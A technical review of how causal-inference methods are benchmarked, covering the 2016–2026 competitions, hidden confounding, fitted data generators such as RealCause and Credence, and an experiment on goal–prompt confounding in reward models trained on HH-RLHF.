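where f(x) combines the mother's age, a blood measurement of the child and an endocrine condition of the mother. Under strong selection κ₁ is 3 and κ₂ is −1, so a rise in f from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of treatment from 73% to 12%. Under weak selection, with values of 0.5 and 0, it goes from 50% to 38%. The expected untreated outcome rises as π falls, so the children who would do best anyway are the least likely to be treated.

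Three methods did particularly well under targeted selection, and all three included the estimated propensity score as a covariate in the outcome model. This likely helped because a tree model penalized for complexity may attribute to the treatment a difference that several covariates produce together. The propensity score combines those covariates into one number, which the model can use instead. This result qualifies the 2016 lesson that modelling the outcome alone is enough. Targeted selection is common in practice, but Hahn and colleagues think randomly generated formulas like those of 2016 are unlikely to produce it.

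The intervals fell short again in 2017, when no method reached 95% coverage even though the 250 datasets from each process differed only in their noise. For the 2022 competition, the consulting firm Mathematica simulated evaluations of programmes to reduce spending on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. It generated 3,400 datasets from 17 processes, with patients grouped into about 500 medical practices. According to *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025), the organisers, Thal and Finucane, reported that intervals derived from a statistical model generally performed better than those from the bootstrap, which re-estimates the effect on resampled data.

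Of the competitions' findings, the success of tree-based methods has held up best. Dorie and colleagues report that BART was a top performer in the two contests after 2016. Tree-based methods again did best in 2022, but a simple method also finished in the top half that year. *Inverse Probability Weighting Difference-in-Differences (IPWDID)*, by Wei, Epland and Liu, describes this entry, which compared weighted changes over time in the two groups under what they call strong simplifying assumptions.

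Some of the questions the organisers wanted to settle are still open. The 2018 contest varied the size of the datasets and included outcomes that were missing for non-random reasons. Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues (2019), who helped to organise it, say in *Comment* that it had too few participants, and too little description of their methods, to support any meaningful conclusion.

### Every confounder on the table

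The 2016 entrants knew from the start that ignorability held, meaning that the 58 covariates included every confounder. Dorie and colleagues ruled out hidden confounders because including one would have required them either to invent some science for entrants to guess at or to use real science and favour the teams who knew it.

| Round | Simulated studies | Did ignorability hold by construction? |
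|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Observational, real covariates | Yes, and entrants knew |
| 2017 | Observational, real covariates | Yes, in every scenario |
| 2018 | Observational, with a random causal structure | Yes, by the co-organisers' account |
| 2019 | Observational, in a low- and a high-dimensional track | Uncertain |
| 2022 | Health-policy evaluations over four years | Uncertain |
| 2026 | Randomised trials with five arms | Yes, through randomisation |

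For 2018, the evidence for this is that Karavani and colleagues list strong ignorability (ignorability plus overlap) among the assumptions of the contests up to then. The 2019 and 2022 rounds are harder to classify, but their scoring matters more. The 2019 call, *Causal inference data challenge* (2019), listed bias, variance, mean squared error and coverage as the criteria for judging entries, and the 2022 entrants also competed to estimate effects. None of the rounds seems to have rewarded entrants for detecting or reporting hidden confounding.

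The epidemiologist Hernán thinks this limit is close to unavoidable. In *Comment*, Hernán (2019) supposes that birth weight does not affect IQ, but that harmful events in the womb lower both. If nobody recorded those events, every method in the contest would report an effect that does not exist, and the organisers would learn little from their failure.

Hernán makes the same argument about variables that an analyst should not adjust for. One example is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Adjusting for it can create an association between them where none existed. An analyst generally cannot tell colliders from confounders from the data alone and needs to know the subject. A contest that hides the meaning of the covariates cannot test that knowledge. Hernán compares people who want practical advice from these contests to a farmer who asks a university how to get more milk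 and receives a solution for "a spherical cow in a vacuum".

In *Comment*, Zhao, Keele and Small (2019) call for more attention to other parts of an observational study, though they do not generally question the results. They argue that hidden confounders probably cause larger errors in practice than badly fitting models, and that a clever study design matters more than the choice of estimator. A blog post, *Automated Predictive Evaluation of Causal Inference Competitions*, makes the related point that once the organisers guarantee ignorability, the task for every method is to predict the outcome from the covariates and the treatment.

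In their reply, the organisers, Dorie and colleagues, agree that hidden confounding is probably often the larger problem, but remark that most research in the field assumes there is none. They argue in defence that several widely used methods did poorly even with every confounder available, which is a reason to stop recommending them. They add that a researcher who has removed hidden bias through good design still needs an estimator.

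This defence seems right, but it justifies using the contests to reject methods more than to endorse them. A high rank gives no information about the error an unrecorded confounder would cause, which could be many times larger than the 0.05 standard deviations that separated success from failure in 2016.

Dorie and colleagues also doubt that contests must always assume ignorability. Entrants could submit bounds on the effect, or a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the estimate would change if a hidden confounder of a given strength existed. The organisers could then check whether the bounds contained the truth and how wide they were. This answers part of Hernán's objection, because methods that all give the wrong point estimate may still differ in how well they convey the uncertainty. Scoring would be difficult, as Dorie and colleagues acknowledge, because entrants could capture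 the truth simply by submitting very wide bounds.

The latest round, by contrast, removed even the measured confounding. Perrett, Deshpande and Hill (2026), in *More Treatments More Problems*, say that machine-learning methods now perform quite well in observational studies with one treatment. Their contest, which opened in January 2026, instead simulated 9,000 randomised trials that each compared four treatments with no intervention. Entrants had to estimate all four effects and name the best treatment for individuals, subgroups and whole populations. In a third of the trials, only one treatment works on average. This is meant to detect methods that pull all the estimates towards a common mean. The contest was designed to test how methods estimate several effects at once, not how well they remove bias.

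### Formulas that favour some methods

Part of the 2016 data also favours some estimators by design, even though the organisers were separate from the entrants. To study how the outcome formulas influence the ranking, Curth and van der Schaar used three of the 77 settings. All three contain exponentials, and they differ only in how much the treatment effect varies. In the first, the exponential cancels and the effect is constant, which should favour direct methods, as in the altered version of IHDP. The effect varies a little in the second and a lot in the third, so these should favour direct methods less. Only two of the 77 settings have a constant effect, so the contest's overall averages reflect very little of how methods perform when a treatment works equally well for everyone.

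The choice of settings also affects how to interpret the main finding of 2016. The outcome formula is linear in only six of the 77 settings, because the organisers were more interested in cases where simple methods fail. The other 71 allow for polynomials, jumps or exponentials, so flexible outcome models will naturally do well on them. But the treatment formula is also nonlinear in 71 settings, and flexible models of the treatment did not bring the same benefit. The advantage of modelling the outcome rather than the treatment is therefore more informative than the advantage of flexibility.

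Jennifer Hill, one of the five organisers of the 2016 competition, had proposed BART for causal inference in 2011, in the paper that introduced the IHDP data. Other researchers submitted BART to the competition, and the organisers came from different fields, which they hoped would keep the data from favouring one type of method. There is no sign of favouritism, but keeping the true effects secret cannot prevent organisers and entrants from sharing a view of what realistic data look like.

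### Keeping the test blind

The separation was weaker in 2017. The organisers, Hahn and colleagues, entered four methods themselves, two of them after seeing results presented at the conference. One of the late entries, Bayesian causal forests, which Hahn and Murray had helped to develop, was among the three methods that did best under targeted selection. The other two came from Carnegie and Hill, who were not organising that round, so the finding does not depend on the organisers' entry. But as evidence for Bayesian causal forests specifically, the result is closer to what a method's inventors would report in an ordinary paper.

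The 2017 round also had an error in its code, which used the wrong formula for the true effects in the 2,000 datasets where the amount of noise varied between groups. Hahn and colleagues discarded the results from those datasets. The contest report is also inconsistent about the source of the covariates. It lists IHDP, but it also describes them as the covariates of the 2016 contest, which came from the Collaborative Perinatal Project. The true effect in a simulation is known only if the code is correct, and a contest at least exposes the code to many people with a reason to check it.

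Entrants can also exploit patterns across datasets. Perrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical contest where the average effect is always 4. Anyone who analysed all the datasets would notice the estimates clustering around 4 and could submit that as the answer. IHDP, with its fixed average effect on the treated children, has nearly this flaw. The 2026 organisers therefore drew new effect sizes for every trial, scrambled the names of the treatments and generated most of the outcome formulas at random. To do so they gave up real covariates, so this round is fully synthetic.

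The 2016 contest stopped being blind once the organisers published their code and data so that anyone could test further methods. The data then became an ordinary benchmark. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling*, for example, uses the first ten datasets from each setting. Researchers who use the data this way can adjust a method until it scores well, just as they can with IHDP. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reuses the contest to test an AI model, ChatGPT Codex 5.2, against the human entrants. It argues that the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training because the entrants' code was never released. This reduces the risk somewhat, but the simulation code has been public for years, and so has a software package with the improved versions of BART.

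Karavani and colleagues propose a contest that would keep the blinding but use real data instead of simulations. A committee would collect randomised trials whose results are about to be published. Entrants would receive each trial's protocol and a database of routine patient records, choose the patients and confounders with help from experts, and submit an estimate before the trial's results came out. The proposal is modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in which biologists predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories are about to determine.

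Such a contest would reward the subject knowledge that Hernán finds missing, and a hidden confounder could bias the estimates as it does in practice. It would also be slow and expensive. Only a few suitable trials finish at any time, compared with thousands of simulated datasets. A wrong answer could come from any step between choosing the patients and fitting the model, so Karavani and colleagues would ask teams to submit each step as a separate module. The organisers could then swap modules between entries to find which one caused the error.

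## Fitting simulations to real data, or varying them systematically

One change to a formula reversed the ranking of methods on IHDP, and most settings in the 2016 contest had curved outcomes because the organisers preferred them. Researchers who want less arbitrary tests have two main options. They can aim for realism by fitting the simulation's formulas to a real dataset, or for control by continuing to invent formulas but varying them deliberately and recording which changes make a method fail.

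### How to fit a generator

A generator is a model that produces artificial records resembling a real dataset. Researchers can use it to produce both potential outcomes for the same person.

Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations*, fit simulations to real data with pairs of neural networks trained against each other. In each pair, a generator turns random numbers into fake records, and a "critic" gives every record a score. Training alternates between adjusting the critic to make the average scores of real and fake records differ as much as possible and adjusting the generator to shrink that difference. For example, the real data might be a single variable centred on 5, while the generator's output has the same shape but is centred on 0. If the critic's slope is limited to 1, the average scores can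 differ by at most 5. The generator can reduce that maximum only by moving its output towards the real data.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to LaLonde's job-training data in five steps:

1. They trained one generator to produce covariates, such as age, education and earlier earnings, for treated and untreated people.
2. They trained another to produce earnings in 1978, given the covariates and the treatment.
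3. They generated a population of one million people and drew each person's earnings both with and without the training.
4. They took the average difference among the treated people as the true effect.
5. They drew 2,000 samples from this population and ran 13 estimators on each.

With the trial's own control group, most estimators had errors of about $500. With a comparison group from a national survey, their errors ranged from $510 for weighting by a simple propensity model to $2,140 for a linear outcome model, while a plain comparison of averages was off by more than $11,000. No estimator was best in every setting, though doubly robust ones generally did well.

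The generated data looked much like the real data, but not in every important respect. In the real trial, trainees earned about $1,800 more than controls in 1978, compared with about $1,340 more in the generated version. Athey and colleagues found the results broadly stable when they changed the sizes of the networks' layers, and the more flexible doubly robust estimators did well each time. But under one of the two alternative designs, the simple weighting method that had ranked first fell to ninth, and its error rose from $510 to $1,150.

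*RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) keeps the real covariates and fits a model of treatment and outcome. One part of the model gives each person's probability of treatment, and the other gives the distribution of the outcome under each treatment. To generate a record, the program picks a real person's covariates, draws a treatment and then draws an outcome. When the researchers entered treatment as another input, the network tended to underestimate the treatment's effect, so they gave each treatment its own output branch, as in TARNet.

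RealCause also has three "knobs" for changing the data after fitting. The overlap knob pushes each propensity score towards 0 or 1. At its halfway setting, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.15. The heterogeneity knob pulls every individual effect towards the average, and the scale knob sets the size of the average effect. Turning a knob gives the researcher more control but makes the simulated data less like the real dataset.

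Credence, from Parikh, Vajao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, lets the user choose both the effect and the hidden confounding. The user writes down two functions. The first, f(x), is the CATE. The second, g, takes one potential outcome and compares the people who received that treatment with similar people who did not:

g(x, 1) = E[Y(1) | x, treated] − E[Y(1) | x, untreated]

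g(x, 0) = E[Y(0) | x, untreated] − E[Y(0) | x, treated]

If no confounder is hidden, g is zero everywhere.

Credence then draws treatments in the same proportion as in the real data, generates covariates given the treatment, and generates a pair of potential outcomes given both. The last two steps use variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. Once trained, they can generate new records from random numbers instead of compressed ones. The training loss for the outcomes rises when the network rebuilds the observed outcome badly, when the effect departs from f, and when the confounding departs from g. Two weights, α and β, determine how strictly the network must follow the user's choices when they conflict with the data.

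| | Wasserstein-GAN designs | RealCause | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates | Generated | Real | Generated |
| True effect | Follows from the fitted model | Follows from the fitted model, then adjustable | The user's choice of f, approximately |
| Hidden confounding | None | None | The user's choice of g, approximately |

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half the people in a dataset received a treatment, and the outcome was a success for 70% of the treated and 40% of the untreated. At least two different data-generating processes could have produced these records.

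In one world, there is no hidden confounding. Everybody has a 0.7 chance of success with the treatment and a 0.4 chance without it, so the effect is 0.3.

In the other world, the treatment does nothing. Success depends on an unrecorded trait. People with the trait succeed with probability 0.8, and people without it succeed with probability 0.3. The trait is present in 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. The success rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7 among the treated and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 among the untreated.

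Every possible record has the same probability in both worlds, so fitting a generator to the observed data cannot distinguish them, however flexible the generator is or however many records it has. RealCause and the GAN designs assume that the recorded covariates include every confounder, so they would rebuild the world where the effect is 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 from 0.7 would get a perfect score on the resulting benchmark, but the answer would be wrong by 0.3 if the records came from the other world.

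Neal and colleagues deliberately exclude hidden confounders so that hidden confounding can't explain a method's poor score. This is reasonable for comparing estimators, but it means the data are "realistic" only in their observed variables.

Credence can produce either world, and any mixture of them. With half the people treated, the effect and the hidden confounding have to satisfy

f = 0.3 − [g(1) − g(0)] / 2

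In the table, the hidden confounding makes the treated better off than the untreated by the same amount k under either treatment, so g(1) = k and g(0) = −k.

| Hidden advantage of the treated, k | True effect | Result of subtraction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All four rows match the observed success rates exactly. Fitting therefore narrows the choice to combinations of f and g that agree with the data, but the user still has to pick one. Some combinations cannot agree with the data. Setting both f and g to zero, for example, would require treated and untreated people to succeed equally often, which they do not here, so Credence would have to compromise between fitting the data and following the user's instructions. Parikh and colleagues used this setting for their two studies of real data,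 so it would matter how far each generator had departed from it.

They suggest two ways to choose g. The user can leave out recorded covariates one at a time, measure how much the estimate moves, and take the largest shift as a guide to how much a hidden confounder might move it. Or the user can search a family of functions for the f and g that worsen the estimates most, and then prefer the method that performs best under them. The first is a sensible starting point, but a hidden confounder can be stronger than any recorded one.

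Fitted generators also make an assumption about how each person's two outcomes are related. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), which still uses RealCause as a benchmark, notes that RealCause draws the two outcomes independently. If a treatment raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, independent draws imply that 12% of people would succeed only without the treatment (0.4 × 0.3) and 42% only with it (0.7 × 0.6). But the same success rates are possible if the treatment harms nobody and helps 30%. The average effect is 0.3 in both cases, so the assumption doesn't affect benchmarks that score estimates of the ATE or CATE, but it does determine the right answer to questions about how many people a treatment harms.

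### Passing a test of realism

Neal and colleagues used two-sample tests to check for evidence that their generated records and the real ones came from different distributions. All but two of the tests showed no such evidence. Those two tested the relationship between treatment and outcome in one version of the LaLonde data.

Passing such a test is weak evidence if the test could not have detected an important difference. Neal and colleagues checked for this by running the same tests on a linear generator. The tests rejected it on several datasets, so they have some power. But the linear generator passed every test on IHDP, even though the untreated outcome there follows an exponential curve.

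IHDP also allows a direct comparison with the true effects. RealCause's average effect was close, at 4.19 against a true 4.02, but its reported PEHE, which measures error in individual-level effects, was 51.5. Neal and colleagues attribute this error to a training sample of only 374 children, and the errors on four larger simulated datasets were small. Even so, RealCause passed every realism test on IHDP while its individual-level effects were far from the original ones.

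### Do fitted simulations pick the right method?

A fitted simulation might at least identify the best estimator for the dataset it imitates. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński examined this in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (2018) for two simpler designs that economists had already recommended.

The placebo design tests estimators only on untreated people. The researcher uses the full data to estimate how likely each person is to get the treatment, then labels some of the untreated people as treated according to those estimates. The true effect of this fake treatment is zero, so a good estimator should find no effect. In the structured design, the researcher picks a standard distribution for each variable, such as a log-normal for earnings, estimates its parameters from the real data and draws new records from the fitted distributions.

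An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose estimator A has no bias and a variance of 4, while B has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. Their errors are 4 and 10, so A is better. If a simulation gets both variances right but shows no bias for B, the errors come out as 4 and 1 and the researcher picks B. Advani and colleagues show that a simulation is guaranteed to lead to the right choice only if it reproduces the estimators' biases and the order of their variances, but a researcher who already knew the biases would have little need for the simulation.

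The placebo design is especially likely to miss anything peculiar to treated people, because it includes no treated people. In one example, Advani and colleagues made outcomes more variable under treatment and compared linear regression with inverse propensity weighting. Over 1,000 samples, the placebo design picked the better estimator 1.9% of the time and the structured design 3.0%. Without the extra variability, the figures were 97.6% and 100%. The researchers built the example to expose the weakness, so these percentages do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

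Their test on real data is more informative about that. They treated LaLonde's trainees and a survey comparison group as a complete population, drew 1,000 samples from it and measured how well seven estimators recovered the trial's estimate of $1,794. They then ran both designs on every sample to see whether the simulations would have predicted this performance. Because the trial's estimate is uncertain, they repeated the exercise with the trial's control group in place of the trainees, where the true effect is zero. In a third version, they filled in the missing outcomes by matching, so that ignorability held by construction.

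Using the simulations to choose the estimator with the least bias was no better than choosing at random, and often worse. In two of the three versions, the predicted ranking ran opposite to the true one. In one version, the chosen estimator had on average 30 to 37 times the bias of the best one. The simulations were more useful for mean squared error, which depended mostly on variance in these data. However, the chosen estimator's error could still be twice the minimum, and bootstrapping the real records worked at least as well and often better.

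These findings come from one job-training programme and from generators much cruder than a neural network. The GAN designs and RealCause model treated and untreated outcomes separately, so they could capture the extra variability that made the placebo design fail. Parikh and colleagues also report better results for Credence. On two invented processes, it broadly reproduced the true ranking of the methods when the chosen f and g resembled the real ones, and on the LaLonde data its ranking was largely similar to the one based on the trial. But it is hard to choose an f that resembles the real one, because f is the unknown effect that the analyst wants to estimate. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to run several estimators and look at the range of answers, which seems safer than relying on the estimator that performs best in one fitted simulation.

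### Generators that resemble the methods they test

A fitted simulation can also favour methods built like its generator. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) calls a closely related problem congeniality bias, a term from psychology for preferring information that agrees with one's beliefs.

Curth and van der Schaar studied how to choose among effect estimators when the true effects are unknown. One common approach is to fit an additional estimator to held-out data, treat its output as the truth, and pick the candidate that comes closest. They suspected that this would favour candidates similar to the additional estimator. They tested ten candidates, made by combining five meta-learners with either linear regression or boosted trees. When they failed to pick the best candidate, several criteria disproportionately often picked one of the same type as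 the estimator they were based on. For example, a criterion based on an S-learner tended to pick S-learners. Criteria that used pseudo-outcomes, like those of the DR-learner, had less of this bias.

The same reasoning applies to generators, although the experiment did not test them. In a fitted simulation, the "true" effect is the output of a model, and every model smooths the data in its own way. A linear generator produces straight-line effects, which linear regression recovers perfectly, even if the real effects are curved. A generator made from decision trees would produce stepped effects, which suit a forest. Since RealCause has the same branching structure as TARNet, it may well suit TARNet and its relatives. Neal and colleagues' comparison avoided the most obvious form of this problem by testing methods such as linear models, trees and support vector machines, but later users may compare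 neural networks on the same data.

Fitting therefore limits a researcher's freedom to invent favourable formulas, but the choice of generator can restore some of that freedom. One remedy is to repeat the comparison with different kinds of generator and trust only the rankings that stay the same. Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) partly do this in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, using three RealCause datasets alongside 75 from the 2016 contest. They also found that criteria based on a T-learner, which had done poorly in Curth and van der Schaar's study, were never clearly beaten once software had tuned them carefully. Some apparent weaknesses of a type of criterion may therefore come from a badly fitted stand-in.

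### The case for controlled experiments

Poinsot and colleagues argue that fully synthetic experiments should come before tests on fitted data, though they do not claim that synthetic experiments are enough or that realism has no value. A generator such as RealCause is a causal model that rests on assumptions and can fail, so researchers have to test it where the truth is known before using it to judge other methods. Only synthetic data make this possible for every kind of causal question.

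They support this with a new test of RealCause on IHDP, which showed that the published error was low by chance. They first reproduced that error, 0.17 in the average effect. When they changed only the random seed, which affects training, the error averaged 0.38 over 20 seeds and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 different IHDP runs, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. In one run, where the true effect was −0.6, the error averaged 6.2 across seeds.

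A generator with the wrong average effect can still serve as a benchmark, because methods have to recover the generator's effect, not the original one. But such a benchmark doesn't represent the original dataset, and Poinsot and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods can change with the seed. This instability is probably milder on datasets larger than IHDP, which is small and has extreme runs. Users can easily check by fitting the generator several times.

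Poinsot and colleagues also tested the effect of breaking a single assumption of CausalNF, a neural method that estimates what would have happened to a particular unit under a different treatment. The method's theory requires every causal mechanism to be smooth and reversible, so that the unrecorded influences, or noise, can be worked out from the data. They broke this requirement by passing the noise through a function shaped like a bent line or a wave. The errors did not increase significantly, which suggests that the method can tolerate some violations. They caution that the example may have been easy because the noise interacted little with the other variables.

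They then trained CausalNF on two models that produce identical observed data but imply different answers about individuals, much like the two worlds above. The method consistently settled on the same model, so its errors were large whenever the other was true. Theory already implies that no method could use such data to tell the models apart. The experiment also shows that CausalNF errs in a consistent direction, so a user who reran it and got the same answer would learn nothing about the ambiguity.

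From this, Poinsot and colleagues derive four principles. Researchers should use synthetic data, state their design choices, look beyond average accuracy to cases where the method's assumptions fail, and build shared testing frameworks. The second principle is the most specific. A paper should describe the causal models it covers, the questions asked of them, the training data, the program that generates the examples, and how often that program produces each kind of example. These frequencies are easy to overlook, but they can change which method scores best. Linear regression may have the best average accuracy if the program draws linear outcomes nine times out of ten and the worst if it draws them one time in ten, even though the range of cases is the same.

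They also recommend starting with a simple case and adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden confounder, a smaller sample or biased selection. Curth and van der Schaar, for example, wrote their own formulas for the covariates from the 2016 contest, with three settings to vary: the share of covariates that change the treatment effect, whether the methods receive the covariates in a form that suits linear regression, and whether treatment is random. As the theory of direct estimators predicts, the R- and DR-learners did well when few covariates changed the effect, and the T-learner caught up as that share grew. A medical researcher who expects only one or two characteristics to change the treatment effect can use that result.

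Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully varied simulation leaves out the "unknown unknowns" of a real application. Real data can partly make up for this by showing which covariate patterns, sample sizes and degrees of overlap are common. A sensible approach is to take these features from a real dataset and vary the effect and the hidden confounding, which researchers cannot determine from any dataset.

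### Why failure counts for more than success

A method should do well on a simulation that satisfies all its assumptions and provides plenty of data. If it does badly, the researcher has a strong reason to reject it or look for a mistake in the code, because the method is unlikely to do better on real data. Good performance shows only that the method works where those assumptions hold.

Passing an easy simulation can be much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new methods would be reliable on real data, and that 95% of the reliable methods and 80% of the unreliable ones pass an easy simulation. Passing then raises the chance that a method is reliable only from 50% to 54%, because most unreliable methods pass too, while failing lowers it to 20%. If 80% of the reliable methods and 20% of the unreliable ones passed a harder simulation, passing would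 raise the chance to 80%, and failing would again lower it to 20%.

This is the best argument for tests that break assumptions, but a harder test is not always more informative. As the debate over the contests showed, researchers learn little when a hidden confounder biases every method equally, unless the methods can report bounds. Failure is also less informative when the conditions are implausible, as in the most extreme IHDP runs.

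A good score on a fitted simulation is stronger evidence than one on an arbitrary formula, because the method has worked with realistic covariates and a realistic pattern of treatment. But if the generator leaves out hidden confounding, the method has still succeeded only under favourable assumptions. In the table of four possible worlds, a method that misses the effect of 0.3 in the top row, where nothing is hidden, has failed the easiest test. Subtraction recovers that effect exactly but gives the wrong answer in the other three rows, although the data are the same in all four.

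## Simulated confounding between users' goals and their prompts

Hidden confounding can also affect preference data. People choose both what to ask a chatbot and which answer they like, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a user's goal can influence both choices. To test whether a reward model can cope with this confounding, they took a real preference dataset and controlled how closely the users' goals matched their prompts.

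Suppose beginners mostly ask a chatbot easy programming questions and like long explanations, while experts mostly ask hard questions and like short answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that the preferred length depends on the question's difficulty, when it actually depends on the user's expertise. It would still predict most new labels from the same users correctly. But when an expert asks an easy question, it would score the long answer higher, even though the expert wants a short one.

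### Ignorability and latent overlap

Predicting how people would label texts they have not seen requires several assumptions. The most basic is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the person's potential label for the texts they saw. Another, ignorability, fails in the programming example because what people ask is related to what they like. Recording each user's expertise and adjusting for it would restore ignorability if nothing else about the users influences both their questions and their preferences.

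Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call their requirement of overlap among underlying features, rather than among whole texts, latent overlap. The features are "latent" because nobody records them. If z is a combination of features and c is the user's goal, the condition is

P(z | c) > 0 for every z and c

Ten yes-or-no features and two possible goals make 2,048 combinations, which a large dataset could cover. But latent overlap is hard to check because, unlike a hospital counting how many of its elderly patients received a drug, a developer can't count combinations of features that nobody has named.

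### A dataset with adjustable confounding

The main experiment uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. "HH" stands for helpful and harmless, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model with a reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the two tasks given to crowdworkers. In one, they asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The core dataset has 44,000 comparisons from the first task and 42,000 from the second. For training, researchers reverse the red-teaming choices so that the less harmful reply counts as preferred.

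The type of prompt therefore nearly reveals the standard by which the worker judged the replies. This was a problem for Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who wanted to study reward models that don't know the standard in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their models recognised the type of prompt and judged accordingly. To break the link, they relabelled a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so the new label shows which reply is less harmful for an ordinary question and which is more helpful for a red-teaming prompt. The language model GPT-3.5 produced the new labels, following instructions based on those for the human workers.

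Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extra labels to restore the correlation between goals and prompts at a chosen strength. Each example has a goal, helpful or harmless, and a prompt from one of the two subsets. The parameter ρ, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, is the share of examples in which the prompt matches the goal. At 0.5, with equal numbers of each goal, the type of prompt carries no information about the goal. At 1.0, users who want helpful replies write only ordinary prompts and users who want harmless replies write only red-teaming prompts, as in the original dataset.

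Suppose 100 users want harmless replies, 100 want helpful ones, each user writes one prompt, and ρ is 0.8. Then 80 of the red-teaming prompts come from users who want harmless replies and 20 from users who want helpful ones. If one reply complies, the other refuses, and everyone chooses strictly by their goal, the refusal wins 80 times out of 100. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the goal would give the refusal a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If all 200 users judged the same two replies, the lead would be zero.

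Inverse propensity weighting corrects this. As in the example with two age groups, each of the 80 matched users gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 20 mismatched users gets a weight of 5, so each group's weights total 100. The calculation requires knowing every user's goal, and it fails at ρ = 1.0, where there are no mismatched users to weight.

### The three reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward models that all use frozen embeddings from the language model Llama-3-8B. Llama turns each text into a list of numbers and does not change while the reward models are trained.

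The Base model is an ordinary reward model with no separate part for each goal. The Multihead model has shared layers followed by two heads, one for each goal, much as TARNet has one head for each treatment. The Adversarial model adds a classifier that tries to guess the user's goal from the output of the shared layers, while training pushes those layers to make the guess harder. For a comparison in which a user with goal c preferred y₁ to y₂, the reward part of the network minimises

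−log σ(r_c(x, y₁) − r_c(x, y₂)) + λ log q(c)

Here r_c is the reward from the head for that goal, and q(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's true goal. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second falls when the classifier gives the true goal a low probability. The classifier is trained to minimise −log q(c), so it learns to detect any trace of the goal that remains. Gradient reversal trains both in a single pass by flipping the sign of the classifier's gradient when it reaches the shared layers. The weight λ, here 1.0, sets the strength of the penalty relative to the preference loss.

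The penalty should matter more as ρ rises. If the type of prompt is the only clue to the goal, the classifier's lowest possible average loss is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5, 0.50 at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1.0. Random guessing also gives a loss of 0.69, so without confounding the shared layers contain no information about the goal for the penalty to remove.

This method comes from treatment-effect estimation, where it serves the same purpose as CFR's penalty for imbalance between treated and untreated groups. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) shows that a network can balance the groups by discarding information about the confounders, which brings the bias back. In the example with two age groups, a representation that erased age would be perfectly balanced because everybody would look the same, but the estimated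 effect would return to 5.6, when the true effect is 2.

The theory behind balancing avoids this by assuming that the original covariates can be recovered from the representation. Melnychuk and colleagues note that methods usually don't enforce this assumption, and none of the six adversarial methods in their overview does. Two of those six inspired the Adversarial reward model. In HH-RLHF, the harmfulness of a request reveals the user's goal, but it surely also affects which reply is the harmless one, so a strong penalty could remove information that the harmlessness head needs.

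The choice of λ therefore matters. *Adversarial De-confounding in Individualised Treatment Effects Estimation* (2022), which also uses gradient reversal, reports that its estimator is sensitive to this weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar fixed λ at 1.0, and another value might have widened or narrowed the gaps between their models.

### Accuracy on mismatched prompts

The most informative test uses mismatched prompts, where a model that has learned to infer the goal from the prompt will make errors. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

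| ρ | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Adversarial minus Base | Adversarial minus Multihead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

The Adversarial model's 4.6-point lead over Base at ρ = 0.8 is not clear evidence of successful debiasing, because it already leads by 3.7 points at ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding between goal and prompt to remove. The Multihead model also leads Base there, by 2.9 points. Separate heads make it easier to score the same reply differently for users with different goals, which helps whether or not the goals influence the prompts.

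The comparison with Multihead isolates the adversarial part better, because the two models otherwise have the same structure. The lead over Multihead grows from 0.8 to 2.7 points as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This 1.9-point increase is the experiment's best evidence that the adversarial penalty counteracts confounding. The lead over Base grows by only 0.9 points, because Multihead loses ground to Base.

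These differences are small. Even with 10,000 test comparisons, an accuracy of around 60% has a standard error of about half a point, and each growth figure combines four accuracies. A change of 0.9 points could easily be chance. A change of 1.9 points is less likely to be chance, but it comes from one dataset and one value of λ.

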